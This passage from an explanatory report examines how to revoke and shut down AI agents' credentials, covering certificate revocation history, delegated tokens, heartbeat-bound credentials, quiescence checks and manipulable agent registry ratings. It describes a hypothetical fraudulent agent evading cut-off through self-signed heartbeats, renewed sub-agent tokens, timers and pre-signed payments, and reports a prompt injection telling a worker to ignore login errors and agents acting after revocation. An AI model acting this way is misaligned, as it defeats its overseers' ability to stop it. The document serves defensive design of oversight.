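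| Status list | Five minutes, if the verifier keeps copies that long | 16 kilobytes per list before compression | That someone checked one of many credentials | The verifier uses its copy until the time limit |
| Accumulator | When the verifier fetches the new number | All holders must update their proofs | Nothing about individual checks | The verifier uses the old number, which newer proofs won't match |
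| Short expiry | At most the credential's lifetime | A constant stream of renewals | That the agent is still renewing | Honest agents lose access as their credentials expire |

### From notice to enforcement

These times assume that a verifier acts on a revocation once it receives the notice. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. The test used eight gateways, which are programs that decide whether an agent may use a tool such as a database. Two receivers each passed revocation notices to four gateways. Both receivers confirmed that they had stored a notice, but a deliberate network fault kept one from forwarding it.

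The sender's records showed a successful delivery, yet the four uninformed gateways let through every call they received, 112 of the 225 in total. Each of those calls changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions. About half the calls got through because the researchers had assigned that share to those gateways, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails in practice.

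In a further experiment, a working AI agent chose its own calls, and the same kind of fault let through 344 calls after the revocation, causing 145 changes. When the notices reached the gateways, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent attempted. Liu and colleagues therefore count a revocation as complete only when every known gateway has confirmed that it is refusing the agent and nobody has observed further effects during a set period. A shop with several servers has to test that each one refuses the agent, because the auditor's confirmation that the notice arrived isn't enough.

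### Heartbleed and the mass revocations

The web has had several large tests of how quickly certificate owners and authorities revoke certificates. On 7 April 2014, the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL encryption software that many web servers used. Anyone could use the bug to read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its private key, without leaving a trace. By one estimate, up to 17% of encrypted web servers were vulnerable. Their owners needed to install the corrected software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate.

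Attacks began 21.5 hours after the disclosure, according to a summary by Dumitraș (2014), one of the researchers who measured the response. Zhang and colleagues examined certificates from the million most popular websites. Three weeks after the disclosure, over 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and over 87% had not been revoked. Revocations rose up to 40-fold at first but fell sharply at weekends, which suggests people were revoking certificates by hand.

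Even among owners who got a new certificate, 60% left the old one valid, so a thief with the old key could still impersonate the site. Zhang and colleagues calculated that a fifth of these certificates would stay valid for two years or more if nobody revoked them. Dumitraș suspected that many administrators didn't understand why they had to revoke as well as replace. Some may also have thought revoking was pointless. Mutton (2014) reported in *Certificate revocation* that owners revoked more than 80,000 certificates in the first week, but that the checks in major browsers could still leave users exposed.

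After Heartbleed, revocation largely depended on certificate owners acting, but in 2020 Let's Encrypt had to decide for itself whether to revoke certificates. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) describes a fault in how it checked CAA records, where domain owners can state which authorities may issue certificates for their domains. Staff confirmed the fault at 03:08 UTC on 29 February and stopped issuing certificates two minutes later. SecurityWeek (2020) reported that the fault affected 3,048,289 certificates, or 2.6% of those Let's Encrypt had in use.

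Industry rules required Let's Encrypt to revoke all the affected certificates by 03:00 on 5 March. By then, it had revoked or was about to revoke 1,706,505 of them (56%) that it was confident customers had replaced. It also revoked 445 that it treated as the most urgent, because the domain owners had records forbidding it to issue certificates. It left more than a million in place to avoid breaking the websites that used them, and because they would expire within 90 days. This was probably the right choice, since the vast majority posed no security risk, but Let's Encrypt put its customers' convenience ahead of a fixed rule.

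DigiCert, a large commercial authority, faced a similar choice in July 2024. It had left out an underscore in one of its procedures for checking who controls a domain. DigiCert (2024) described the chance of a resulting mix-up as practically negligible, but the rules still required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours, "without exception". SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers* reported that the fault affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers.

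*DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), an incident report on Mozilla's public tracker, gives the timeline. DigiCert filed its first report at 02:17 UTC on 29 July but took until 22:36 to identify and warn the affected customers. The next morning it learned that one customer, Alegeus Technologies, had asked a court to stop the revocation. The court issued a temporary order that evening, and less than an hour later DigiCert decided to allow delays of up to 120 hours.

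DigiCert at first planned to grant the delay only in exceptional circumstances. So many customers claimed to have such circumstances that staff couldn't review the requests in time, and on 1 August DigiCert extended the delay to everyone who hadn't finished replacing their certificates. Some customers had mistaken the warning email for phishing, and most couldn't replace certificates automatically. DigiCert revoked the last website certificates on 3 August, five days after the warning, and expected revocation lists and OCSP to take up to four more hours to show the revocations.

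One participant on the tracker argued that DigiCert should have revoked first and told customers afterwards, which would have broken thousands of websites because of a missing underscore. Revoking first is right for the example agent, because the auditor has to withdraw only one credential and a warning would tip the agent off. The DigiCert case is more like one where the auditor finds a flaw in its own inspections and has to withdraw thousands of credentials from honest agents. Their operators would plead for more time, and some would go to court.

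### The move to shorter lifetimes

The web industry has since decided to rely less on revocation. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records votes in favour from 25 authorities and all four browser makers that voted (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla), with five authorities abstaining and none against. The proposal's explanation describes status services as unreliable, partly because several parties have to act before a revocation takes effect. Expiry dates, by contrast, are in the certificate itself, and browsers enforce them consistently.

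The limit on certificate lifetimes has been 200 days since 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 days on 15 March 2029. Hicks (2026) listed the same dates in a November update. Some authorities are moving faster. Let's Encrypt currently issues 90-day certificates by default and has announced a change to 64 days on 10 February 2027, with 45-day and 6-day certificates as options (*64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027*, 2026). It plans to reach 45 days for everyone by 2028 (*Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*, 2025).

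Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes revocations only in lists. Aas gives privacy as the main reason. Let's Encrypt did not keep records of who asked about which site, but a court or government could have forced it to. The service had also become expensive to run, at about 340 billion requests a month.

If a thief steals a key at a random moment and nobody revokes the certificate, the key stays useful for half the certificate's lifetime on average. That average was 199 days under the old limit, will be 23.5 days under the new one, and is three days for a 6-day certificate. The industry's rules exempt the shortest-lived certificates from the duty to revoke within 24 hours. The maximum lifetime for this exemption was originally ten days, with a planned reduction to seven. The industry therefore accepts several days of exposure to avoid running a revocation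 system for these certificates. Several days may be reasonable for a website whose key has probably not leaked, but it is too long for an agent that is taking money from customers every few minutes.

### Would short expiry stop the example agent?

If credentials lasted an hour, the auditor could shut the agent out of every shop that requires a current audit within about an hour by not renewing its credential, though sessions already open could last longer. Shops wouldn't need to download anything. For this task, short expiry is better than the other methods, and a status list could cover the hour before the credential expires.

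But the auditor's server would normally sign a new credential each hour without anyone inspecting the agent, unless someone had told it not to. If the first complaint arrives after three weeks, the agent will have renewed about 500 times by then. Short expiry means shops refuse the agent sooner after the auditor decides to withdraw its credential, but it doesn't shorten the time the auditor needs to learn of the fraud and investigate it, which in this case is much longer.

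Short-lived credentials are harder to use with long-running agents. South notes that a task can outlast the access token an agent started with, so the agent needs a safe way to get new ones. An agent on a three-day job would have to renew an hourly credential 72 times, and could lose access halfway through a purchase if the auditor's server failed. To prevent this, the auditor could issue two-hour credentials and have agents renew them every hour, so that an agent could keep working through an outage of up to an hour. But an agent that renewed just before the auditor decided to cut it off would keep its access for two hours. If agents still renew every hour, each additional hour of outage they can tolerate also lets a misbehaving agent keep its access for up to an hour longer.

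Sharif's draft favours reliability. It suggests credential lifetimes of 1 to 24 hours for agents with a single task, 7 to 30 days for medium-lived agents and 90 to 365 days for persistent ones. The longest-running agents would therefore get the longest-lived credentials, and stopping them would depend on verifiers checking OCSP. It would be safer to issue many short-lived credentials based on one long-lived inspection result, so that the agent renews its credential every few hours without repeating the inspection.

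The larger obstacle is that there is no issuer whose credentials nearly every service requires agents to have. A website without a valid certificate gets a full-page warning in every major browser, so its owner has little choice but to obtain one and follow the rules. No group of companies has similar power over agents across the shops and services they deal with. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing infrastructure on which other controls depend.

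Sharif's draft would not cover the example agent either. It includes a category for agents that operate without a human operator, but the issuer must still verify the organisation that deployed them, and the example agent has no such organisation. Suppose 60 of the agent's 100 shops require a current audit. After the auditor stops renewing the credential, those 60 turn the agent away within about an hour. The other 40 never asked for the credential, so its expiry doesn't affect them, and they would need to block the agent's key themselves.

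### Distrusting an issuer as a whole

An issuer may also refuse to revoke, or inspect so carelessly that its credentials are worthless. Browser makers can stop trusting such an issuer. Each keeps a root store, a list of the certificate authorities its software accepts. A website's certificate is valid only if a chain of signatures connects it to an authority on that list. If the browser maker removes the authority in a software update, every certificate that depends on it stops working in that browser, and no website owner or authority has to cooperate.

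Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011, after intruders used its systems to issue false certificates for Google and other sites. DigiNotar went bankrupt within weeks. Google acted more gradually in 2024, after Entrust repeatedly failed to follow the rules for certificate authorities. Chrome stopped accepting new Entrust certificates from a set date but continued to accept older ones until they expired, which gave website owners time to switch.

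Browser makers can also target particular keys. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* that Chrome will start showing warnings in March 2027 on sites that depend on certain authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys.

The threat of removal is the main reason authorities take revocation deadlines seriously. DigiCert told its customers that missing the 24-hour limit could lead to distrust. But the Chrome team wrote on the tracker that this delay alone did not justify enforcement and that it would consider the wider context. The threat is more credible against a small authority, because removing a large one would break many websites.

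A shop can drop an auditor from its own list in the same way, though no browser maker will do it for all shops at once. Suppose the auditor has vouched for 5,000 agents and refuses to withdraw the example agent's credential. Dropping the auditor would also turn away the other 4,999 agents, most of them probably honest. Blocking the one agent's key is the better first step, and dropping the auditor makes sense if it keeps refusing in such cases.

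The shop could also copy Chrome's treatment of Entrust and reject only credentials issued after a certain date. If the auditor's credentials last a year, its existing clients keep their access, but so does the example agent, perhaps for many months. If they last an hour, the cutoff blocks the example agent at its next renewal, along with every honest agent that has not yet found another auditor. The shop would have to announce the date well in advance to give honest agents time to switch, and block the example agent's key in the meantime.

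## Stopping sub-agents and work already under way

A shop that blocks the example agent's key may still deal with its two sub-agents, which have their own keys. The sub-agents also have permissions the example agent passed on, and some of their work may already be in a queue that won't check those permissions again.

### How an agent passes on its authority

Suppose a shop hires the example agent to prepare its catalogue. The shop issues the agent a token, a small signed file listing what its holder may do. The token lets the agent edit the catalogue and spend up to $500 at a photo library where the shop has an account, and it expires at 6 p.m. The agent lets one sub-agent, the writer, edit the text and lets the other, the buyer, spend up to $200. The writer then starts its own sub-agent, the translator, which may edit only the French text.

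Under OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, the agent can hand over part of a token by asking the shop's authorisation server to exchange it for a narrower one to give to the writer. *CAPMAS* (2026), a paper on delegation among agents, notes that this takes a network request at every step. Other token formats let the holder narrow a token offline.

A macaroon does this with a keyed hash, a function H that turns a secret and a piece of text into a short string and can't practically be reversed. The shop keeps a secret K and numbers the token 71. It gives the example agent s0 = H(K, "token 71"). To make the writer's token, the agent adds the words "text only" and computes s1 = H(s0, "text only"). The writer receives the number, the restriction and s1, but not s0. The writer can add "French only" for the translator in the same way, but can't remove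 "text only", because that would require s0. When the translator connects, the shop starts from K, repeats the three calculations and compares the final result with the string in the translator's token.

Only someone who knows K can check a macaroon without help. Biscuit, a related format, uses public-key signatures instead. Each holder who narrows the token appends a signed block. *Vouchsafe* (2026), a proposal for offline identity, notes that a verifier can evaluate the whole sequence locally, so the photo library could check the buyer's token with the shop's public key. According to *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, these blocks suit delegation chains well, but Biscuit is only a token format and doesn't establish who the holders are.

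Each OAuth exchange requires a network request, which slows it down but gives the shop's server a record of every token. If the agents narrow tokens offline instead, the shop has a record only of the one token it issued. It doesn't know that the writer, the buyer or the translator exists until that agent connects, so it can't notify or count them. South calls revocation in such chains a largely unsolved problem.

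### Revoking the root but not the branches

The shop's original grant is the root of a small tree of permissions. At noon, the shop revokes the example agent's token.

| Agent | What it may do | If each agent has its own one-hour OAuth token | If the agents narrowed a Biscuit offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example agent | Edit the catalogue, spend $500 | Loses access at noon | The shop refuses it at noon, but the photo library doesn't yet know |
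| Writer | Edit the text | Works until 12:30, if it got its token at 11:30 | The shop refuses it at noon |
| Buyer | Spend $200 on photos | Works until 12:50, if it got its token at 11:50 | Can spend until the photo library learns of the revocation, or until 6 p.m. |
| Translator | Edit the French text | Works until 12:55, if it got its token at 11:55 | The shop refuses it at noon |

The OAuth sub-agents keep working because the standard revocation request names a single token, and theirs are different tokens. The offline tokens are easier to revoke at the shop itself, because every narrowed copy still contains the original block. The shop can refuse all the copies, including ones it has never seen, by refusing that block. It is harder for the shop to notify every other service that accepts the token, or to stop one branch without the rest when it doesn't know what the branches are.

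### Cascading revocation

*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026), a draft that two China Mobile employees submitted to the IETF in April 2026, proposes a single request that can revoke an agent and everything below it. The request specifies an agent, a reason and a "cascade depth". A depth of 0 revokes only the named agent, and −1 also revokes all its descendants. The sender can also ask for a temporary suspension or withdraw only some permissions. The draft's sample reply lists one agent and three sub-agents revoked, 15 tokens cancelled and 15 notices sent.

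To do this, the server must know who delegated to whom. It could keep a record if every delegation went through it, as in an OAuth exchange, but the draft doesn't explain how to build one, and offline tokens would leave gaps. The sample reply gives the status as "completed" without showing that any service acted on the notices. The section on security considerations is still blank, although an attacker who stole permission to send these requests could shut down a whole tree of legitimate agents. The draft is a proposal with no test results and was due to expire on 29 October 2026.

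A service can instead start with the token it receives and check the tokens above it for revocation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) describes a traveller who gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000. The coordinator passes $1,500 of this to an agent that books flights. Each token refers to its parent, so if the traveller revokes the coordinator's token, an airline that follows the references finds the revocation and refuses the booking. The check takes longer for longer chains, and it fails if the airline can't reach whoever keeps the revocation records.

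Their other suggestions include tokens that last only five minutes. In a chain, this works only if no token can outlast its parent. Otherwise the example agent could renew the writer's token just before its own ran out, and the writer could do the same for the translator. The translator would then keep its access for almost 15 minutes after the revocation. If services refuse any token that expires after its parent, the limit is five minutes at every level.

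### Credentials that need a heartbeat

In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), a child agent loses access when its parent stops signing short messages called heartbeats. The parent signs one every ten seconds, and each contains the number of the current ten-second interval. When a child logs in to a service, it attaches the latest heartbeat and signs it together with a random string from the service. The service checks that the heartbeat is recent, that the parent signed it, that the child's credential is tied to this parent, and that the child signed the login. The service needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so the check works even if its connection to the parent fails.

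In Deochake's main example, a service accepts a heartbeat that is up to three 10-second intervals old. If the parent signs heartbeat 0 and then immediately stops, the service still accepts that heartbeat during intervals 0, 1, 2 and 3, a total of 40 seconds, or 41 if the service's clock is a second slow. The general limit is the maximum age plus one interval plus the clock error, which here is 30 + 10 + 1 seconds.

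Deochake measured 39.2 seconds with these settings and synchronised clocks. In a test with live GPT-4o-mini agents, five workers continued after the orchestrator, the agent directing them, stopped. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds observed. With heartbeats and settings that limited the delay to 20 seconds, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then stopped. The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so heartbeats didn't slow them down before the cutoff.

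Another test used a prompt injection that told a worker to ignore login errors and carry on. Safety filters inside the agent let through 20 calls after revocation. With heartbeats, the worker still made ten attempts to continue, but the service refused them all.

The largest multi-level test had 49 agents: a root, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After the root stopped, all the others lost access within 16 seconds, under the limit of 20. Deochake describes the result as a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, comparing 40 seconds with a token that lasts an hour. Against a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold. The tests ran on a single workstation, partly with simulated network faults, and Deochake lists operation across several regions as untested.

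Honest agents also need heartbeats to arrive regularly. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost at random, services wrongly refused 0.15% of logins. But if no heartbeats arrive for 40 seconds, every honest agent below the affected parent loses access.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts heartbeats as a form of cascading revocation if their assumptions about timing and keys hold. Deochake assumes that someone can shut the parent down and that the parent's signing key stays in secure hardware. But if the example agent signs its sub-agents' heartbeats with a key in its own files, it can keep them running indefinitely. To prevent this, the shop would have to sign the heartbeats at the top of the tree, and services would have to require them.

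The shop would also need a separate heartbeat key for each agent it hires, because in the published design all the children of a parent use the same heartbeat. Deochake suggests that a parent can stop one child by no longer sending it heartbeats, but that child could get a copy from a sibling.

### The longest exposure three levels down

The translator is three levels below the shop, with the example agent and the writer in between. How long the translator can keep working after the shop's last heartbeat depends on which heartbeats a service checks.

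If the service checks the heartbeats of the shop, the example agent and the writer, the limit is 41 seconds at any depth, because the shop's heartbeat expires first and the service then refuses the translator. Deochake's results for the 49 agents fit this version, since the lowest level lost access no later than the others. Deochake also says the number of signatures to check grows with depth.

But the verification procedure printed in the paper checks only the direct parent's heartbeat. Suppose every agent obediently stops signing once its own parent's heartbeat has expired. The shop's last heartbeat is number 0, so the example agent can sign heartbeats up to number 3. The writer can rely on number 3 until the end of interval 6, and signs its own last heartbeat, number 6, during that interval. The translator can use number 6 until the end of interval 9, which is 100 seconds after the start.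 With a clock error of one second, the longest exposure is 101 seconds. (Tripling 41 would give 123, but the agents share one numbering of intervals, so the extra interval and the clock error count only once.)

If the writer disobeys and keeps signing, a service that checks only the direct parent will accept the translator indefinitely. Services should therefore check the whole chain whenever the agents themselves may be at fault.

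Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that a 60-second delay allows about 6,000 unauthorised calls at a rate of 100 a second. At that rate, a 41-second delay would allow 4,100. South suggests limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential, so that the damage is limited however fast the agent acts. When agents delegate to sub-agents, someone has to keep a shared count of uses across the chain. Otherwise, an agent with a limit of 20 purchases could give ten sub-agents a limit of 20 each, and together they could make 200 without any of them exceeding its parent's limit.

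### Why an acknowledged revocation doesn't show that work has stopped

All these methods act when an agent presents a credential, so work that has already passed its last credential check can continue after revocation. Suppose the buyer ordered $150 of photos at 11:59 and the photo library put the order in a queue. If the library charges the shop's account at 12:10 without checking the token again, revoking the token at noon does not stop the order.

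Cancelling a task inside the agent's own software may not stop it either. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that in all of them, an action could still take effect after the software had reported the task as cancelled.

A signed blockchain payment can stay valid even longer. The example agent can sign a transfer today and leave it with the buyer, which can submit it next month. An ordinary Ethereum transaction has no expiry date, and revoking the shop's token doesn't affect it. The shop can't cancel the transfer because it doesn't have the agent's key. Anyone who has the key can cancel it by sending a different transaction with the same sequence number, since the network accepts each of an account's sequence numbers only once.

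Services may also keep using stored permissions, as half the gateways did in the test by Liu and colleagues described earlier. A revocation passes through four stages before any gateway enforces it: the issuer records it, a sender queues the notice, a receiver acknowledges the notice, and the receiver stores it.

The records from these four stages can't show whether the revocation worked, because they look the same whether the notice reached every gateway or missed one. Liu and colleagues checked this on eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. Counting a revocation as successful once the receiver had stored the notice gave seven false successes. Waiting for confirmation from every gateway still gave five, for instance when an agent acted before the last confirmation. Their full check, which also requires a set period without further effects, gave none.

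An acknowledgement can even prevent a failure from being repaired. In another of their tests, the sender marked a notice as delivered once the receiver acknowledged it, so the notice was no longer available through a second channel. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping the notice pending until the gateways confirm they are enforcing it.

### Quiescence under a revoked root

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) defines a stricter goal, root-scoped quiescence. A system reaches it when nothing can start a new action using authority from the revoked root, and the services involved have accounted for everything they accepted before they began refusing that authority. It doesn't require every program to stop or earlier actions to be undone.

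In one example, an agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a supplier. Its controller then receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees its program exit. All three ordinary signs of success are misleading, because another worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

For the shop, their procedure would work as follows. Suppose the permission it gave the example agent has version number 7.

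1. The shop's server permanently retires version 7. From then on, it refuses to issue or extend any permission under it.
2. The program coordinating the shutdown finds everything that relies on version 7, including tokens, running tasks, queued messages, timers and reservations.
3. Each service sets up a fence, a check at the last point before an action becomes final. The fence refuses anything that relies on version 7.
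4. The services match each message sent under version 7 with a record that the recipient accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
5. Each service signs a report of what it accepted before its fence went up and what is still open.
6. A separate program combines the reports.

The result is "quiescent" only if the evidence is complete. It is "not quiescent" if something is known to be still active, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory. A timeout never changes either of these last two results to "quiescent".

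The fourth step covers messages in transit between services. The photo library may report that it has no more outgoing messages just after sending one, while a payment company reports that it has received none. Both reports are true, but the message can still trigger a payment when it arrives. Zhu and Wang require a unique number for each message, because the totals sent and received would still match if one message were lost and another duplicated.

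Zhu and Wang's procedure also avoids stopping more work than necessary. If the translator also works for a bookshop, a full cascade could shut it down for both customers. Under the procedure, a task can continue if the bookshop's permission is sufficient by itself and the system authorises the same task again under that permission. Changing the customer's name on the task isn't enough. A task that needs permission from both customers has to stop.

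Zhu and Wang tested 17 scripted cases using a local ledger and a simulated service. In the central comparison, a worker program scheduled an action, confirmed a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway. The action went through in both cases that used cancellation alone and in the one case that retired the old version without a fence. Adding a fence made the service refuse the action in both cases tested. The fence also worked after a restart and against a program that had loaded its data before the shutdown.

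All 17 cases ended as expected, and a separately written checker agreed with each result. The checker also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to contain violations or inconsistencies. The comparison is good evidence that the fence, rather than the cancellation, stops late actions. But Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves and didn't connect the system to any outside provider, so they haven't shown that real queues and payment services can supply the reports the system needs.

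### Telling a stopped agent from a silent one

An agent that makes no calls may have stopped, or it may be waiting for a timer. The checks below use different kinds of evidence, and several require help from the host, meaning whoever operates the machine the agent runs on.

| Check | Evidence needed | If the host doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can extend the old permission | The issuer's server refuses a test request | Still works |
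| Services refuse the old permission | Every known gateway confirms that it refuses the token and all tokens derived from it | Still works, but only for known services |
| All sub-agents are known | A complete record of who passed permissions to whom | Fails for permissions passed on offline |
| No queued or timed work remains | Each queue and scheduler lists its old tasks and refuses to run them | Works for outside services, fails for the agent's own machine |
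| No message is in transit | Matching records from the sender and the recipient | Fails if either of them is on the agent's machine |
| No signed payment is waiting | The key holder uses up the sequence numbers of all unsent transactions | Fails, unless someone else has the key |
| The program has ended | A list of running programs from the host, and from the host of any other copy | Fails |
| Nothing has happened since | Services' own records show no new effects during a set period | Still works, but a waiting agent also passes |

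Zhu and Wang prove that no test can make up for the missing evidence. Suppose an owner who answers no questions has two identical servers. One is idle, and the other holds a timer that will start the translator next Tuesday. Until then, an outsider observes the same thing on both, so a test can declare the idle server safe only if it also wrongly declares the other one safe. If services have no fence that would stop the translator when it starts, the only sound verdict is "indeterminate".

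If the host of the example agent's server doesn't reply, the shop can still get the photo library to refuse token 71 and cancel any orders in its queue. The timer may still start the translator on Tuesday, but neither the shop nor the library will accept its requests under that token. The shop should keep the token on its list of revoked tokens until 6 p.m., when the original and all its narrowed copies expire. The shop can't revoke permissions the agents hold from other customers or control the example agent's own money.

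## Removing an agent from registries and sharing blocklists

New customers have to find the example agent before it can cheat them, and removing it from a directory makes it harder to find. Delisting doesn't affect the agent's key or program. How well it works depends on who runs the directory and how long searchers keep copies of its listings.

### Four places to find an agent

An agent can advertise itself in a file on its own website. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google for communication between agents, gives this file a standard location, so a program that knows the domain name can fetch it in one step. There is no separate listing to withdraw, and only someone who controls the website, its server or its domain name can remove the file. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) notes that the file has no field stating how long a copy stays valid, so each program has to decide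 when to check again.

Administrators of a curated registry can remove entries. One example is the official registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It lists tool servers, not agents, but an agent registry could follow the same rules. The administrators remove servers that don't work and servers submitted repeatedly under different names. They keep servers with bugs or security holes because they prefer to let the directories that copy the registry decide whether to exclude them.

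Removing an entry changes its status to "deleted", but the Model Context Protocol documentation says the description normally remains readable and other directories "may" then drop the server. Those directories copy the registry about once an hour, as the documentation recommends. If the administrators delete an entry at noon, a marketplace that last copied the registry at 11:59 will show the entry until about 12:59, or indefinitely if it ignores the status.

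A federated index connects directories that different organisations run. In NANDA, a design from a team led by MIT researchers, the index returns a small signed record that links to a longer document listing the agent's abilities, credentials and current addresses. An agent can register directly with the index, which gives the index's operator the power to delist it. A company can also list the agent in its own directory and have the index point there, which leaves that power mostly with the company.

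Raskar and colleagues set a design target of revocation in under a second, but stored copies can last much longer. In their sample entry, a client may keep the index record for an hour and an agent's ordinary addresses for one to six hours. If the operator delists an agent at noon, a client that fetched the record just before noon could use it at 12:59 to fetch the longer document, and then rely on the addresses until 6:59 p.m. A client that requires fresh credentials would detect the change sooner, since *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) reports that NANDA's credentials often last less than five minutes. But once two agents have made contact, they don't need the index again until their session expires.

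The example agent's entry is in an on-chain registry, where an outsider can't delete it. Customers mostly find such entries through search sites, and each site can hide an agent from its own results.

| Where customers find the agent | Who can delist it | When searchers notice | Can existing customers still reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File on its own website | Whoever controls the site, server or domain name | When they next fetch the file | Yes, if they saved an address that still works |
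| Curated registry | The registry's administrators | Within about an hour, in directories that copy it hourly and respect deletions | Yes |
| NANDA | The operator of the index or of the company directory | Minutes to about seven hours | Yes |
| On-chain registry | Nobody, except possibly the holder of an upgrade key | When their search site hides the entry; never, if they read the blockchain directly | Yes |

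### Hiding an entry that nobody can delete

A blockchain registry is hard to search directly. To find every agent that writes product catalogues, a program would have to read the registry's whole history and then fetch tens of thousands of files from other servers. A search site does this in advance and answers queries from an ordinary database. The site can hide an agent by leaving one row out of its results, without a blockchain transaction or anyone's permission. A second site with its own database will still show the agent unless it hides the agent too.

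*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes an identity system that would store compact proofs of identity and ownership on a blockchain and use central servers for descriptions and search. The company running those servers could hide an agent within seconds, but the agent could still prove that its identity existed.

Search sites already leave out most entries, usually because there is nothing to show. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 registrations on that chain, all made within eight hours of launch. Only 2,144 linked to a registration file, and only 72 of those links led to a readable one. The makers of Assay Protocol, a discovery service, wrote on Ethereum's developer forum that they had indexed 59 agents with real descriptions on Base, where about 51,000 agents had registered by mid-May.

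An agent may be missing from search results because it is harmful, unfinished or badly formatted. A site that hides an agent for fraud should say so on the agent's page to warn customers who already have the address.

### What the ERC-8004 ratings are worth

Xiong and colleagues tested whether customers could safely rely on the registry's public ratings instead. They collected every identity and reputation event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch in early 2026 until 13 May. They also collected the files that entries linked to, transaction fees, and payments in USDC, a dollar stablecoin.

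| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file with at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
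| Median cost of pushing a score past a threshold | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Of the 173,473 registrations, only about 12,000, or 7%, had a valid file that declared a service. The study's abstract calls these service addresses "live", but the study counted declared addresses, so some may not respond. Many registrations came in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created nearly half of all the agents. Xiong and colleagues recommend a standard test of whether an agent is active, and want search tools to hide entries that fail.

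The ratings don't share a scale. A reviewer can enter almost any number and give it any label, so the same field contains scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Even ratings labeled "review" mix two scales.

The registry's own summary function takes a plain average, so one extreme rating can move it to any value. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of (n + 1)t − nm changes the average to t. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would lower its average to zero, and the contract accepts numbers as low as −10^38.

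Limiting ratings to a range of 0 to 100 would help only a little. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 could reach 90 by adding ten ratings of 100. Most agents have so few ratings that the median agent would need just one. The costs in the table are so low because they are the transaction fee for that single rating. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of changing its score.

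Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings, depending on the chain, had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task to show that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. Reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for any USDC payment to anyone of the type agents use. Only 6.2% of reviewers had made one.

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by creating multiple identities. To look for such attacks, the researchers traced each reviewer's wallet to the address that first funded it and flagged reviewers whose wallets had the same original source. A shared source suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because a company that sets up wallets for unrelated customers could make them look like one party. A careful attacker could also avoid being flagged by funding each wallet from a different source.

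Some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently, though. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain.

These scores can't establish whether an agent has misbehaved. The example agent could buy 100 perfect ratings on Base for about 27 cents, and a competitor could ruin an honest agent's average for less than a cent. An absence of complaints also means little, because many agents have never been rated. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted 386,665 identities across 26 blockchains on 3 August. BNB Smart Chain had 238,206 of them but only 11,705 ratings, so at least 95% of the agents there had none.

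ERC-8004 isn't designed for customers to trust the raw average. Its summary function requires the caller to name the reviewers whose ratings it should count, and the specification warns about Sybils. A shop that counts only ratings from ten businesses it knows gets much better information, but it has to decide whom to trust, just as it would when choosing a blocklist.

### How email blocklists work

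Mail administrators have shared blocklists since 1997. Anyone can set up a mail server without permission, and no authority can cancel the right to send email, so each administrator has to decide what mail to refuse.

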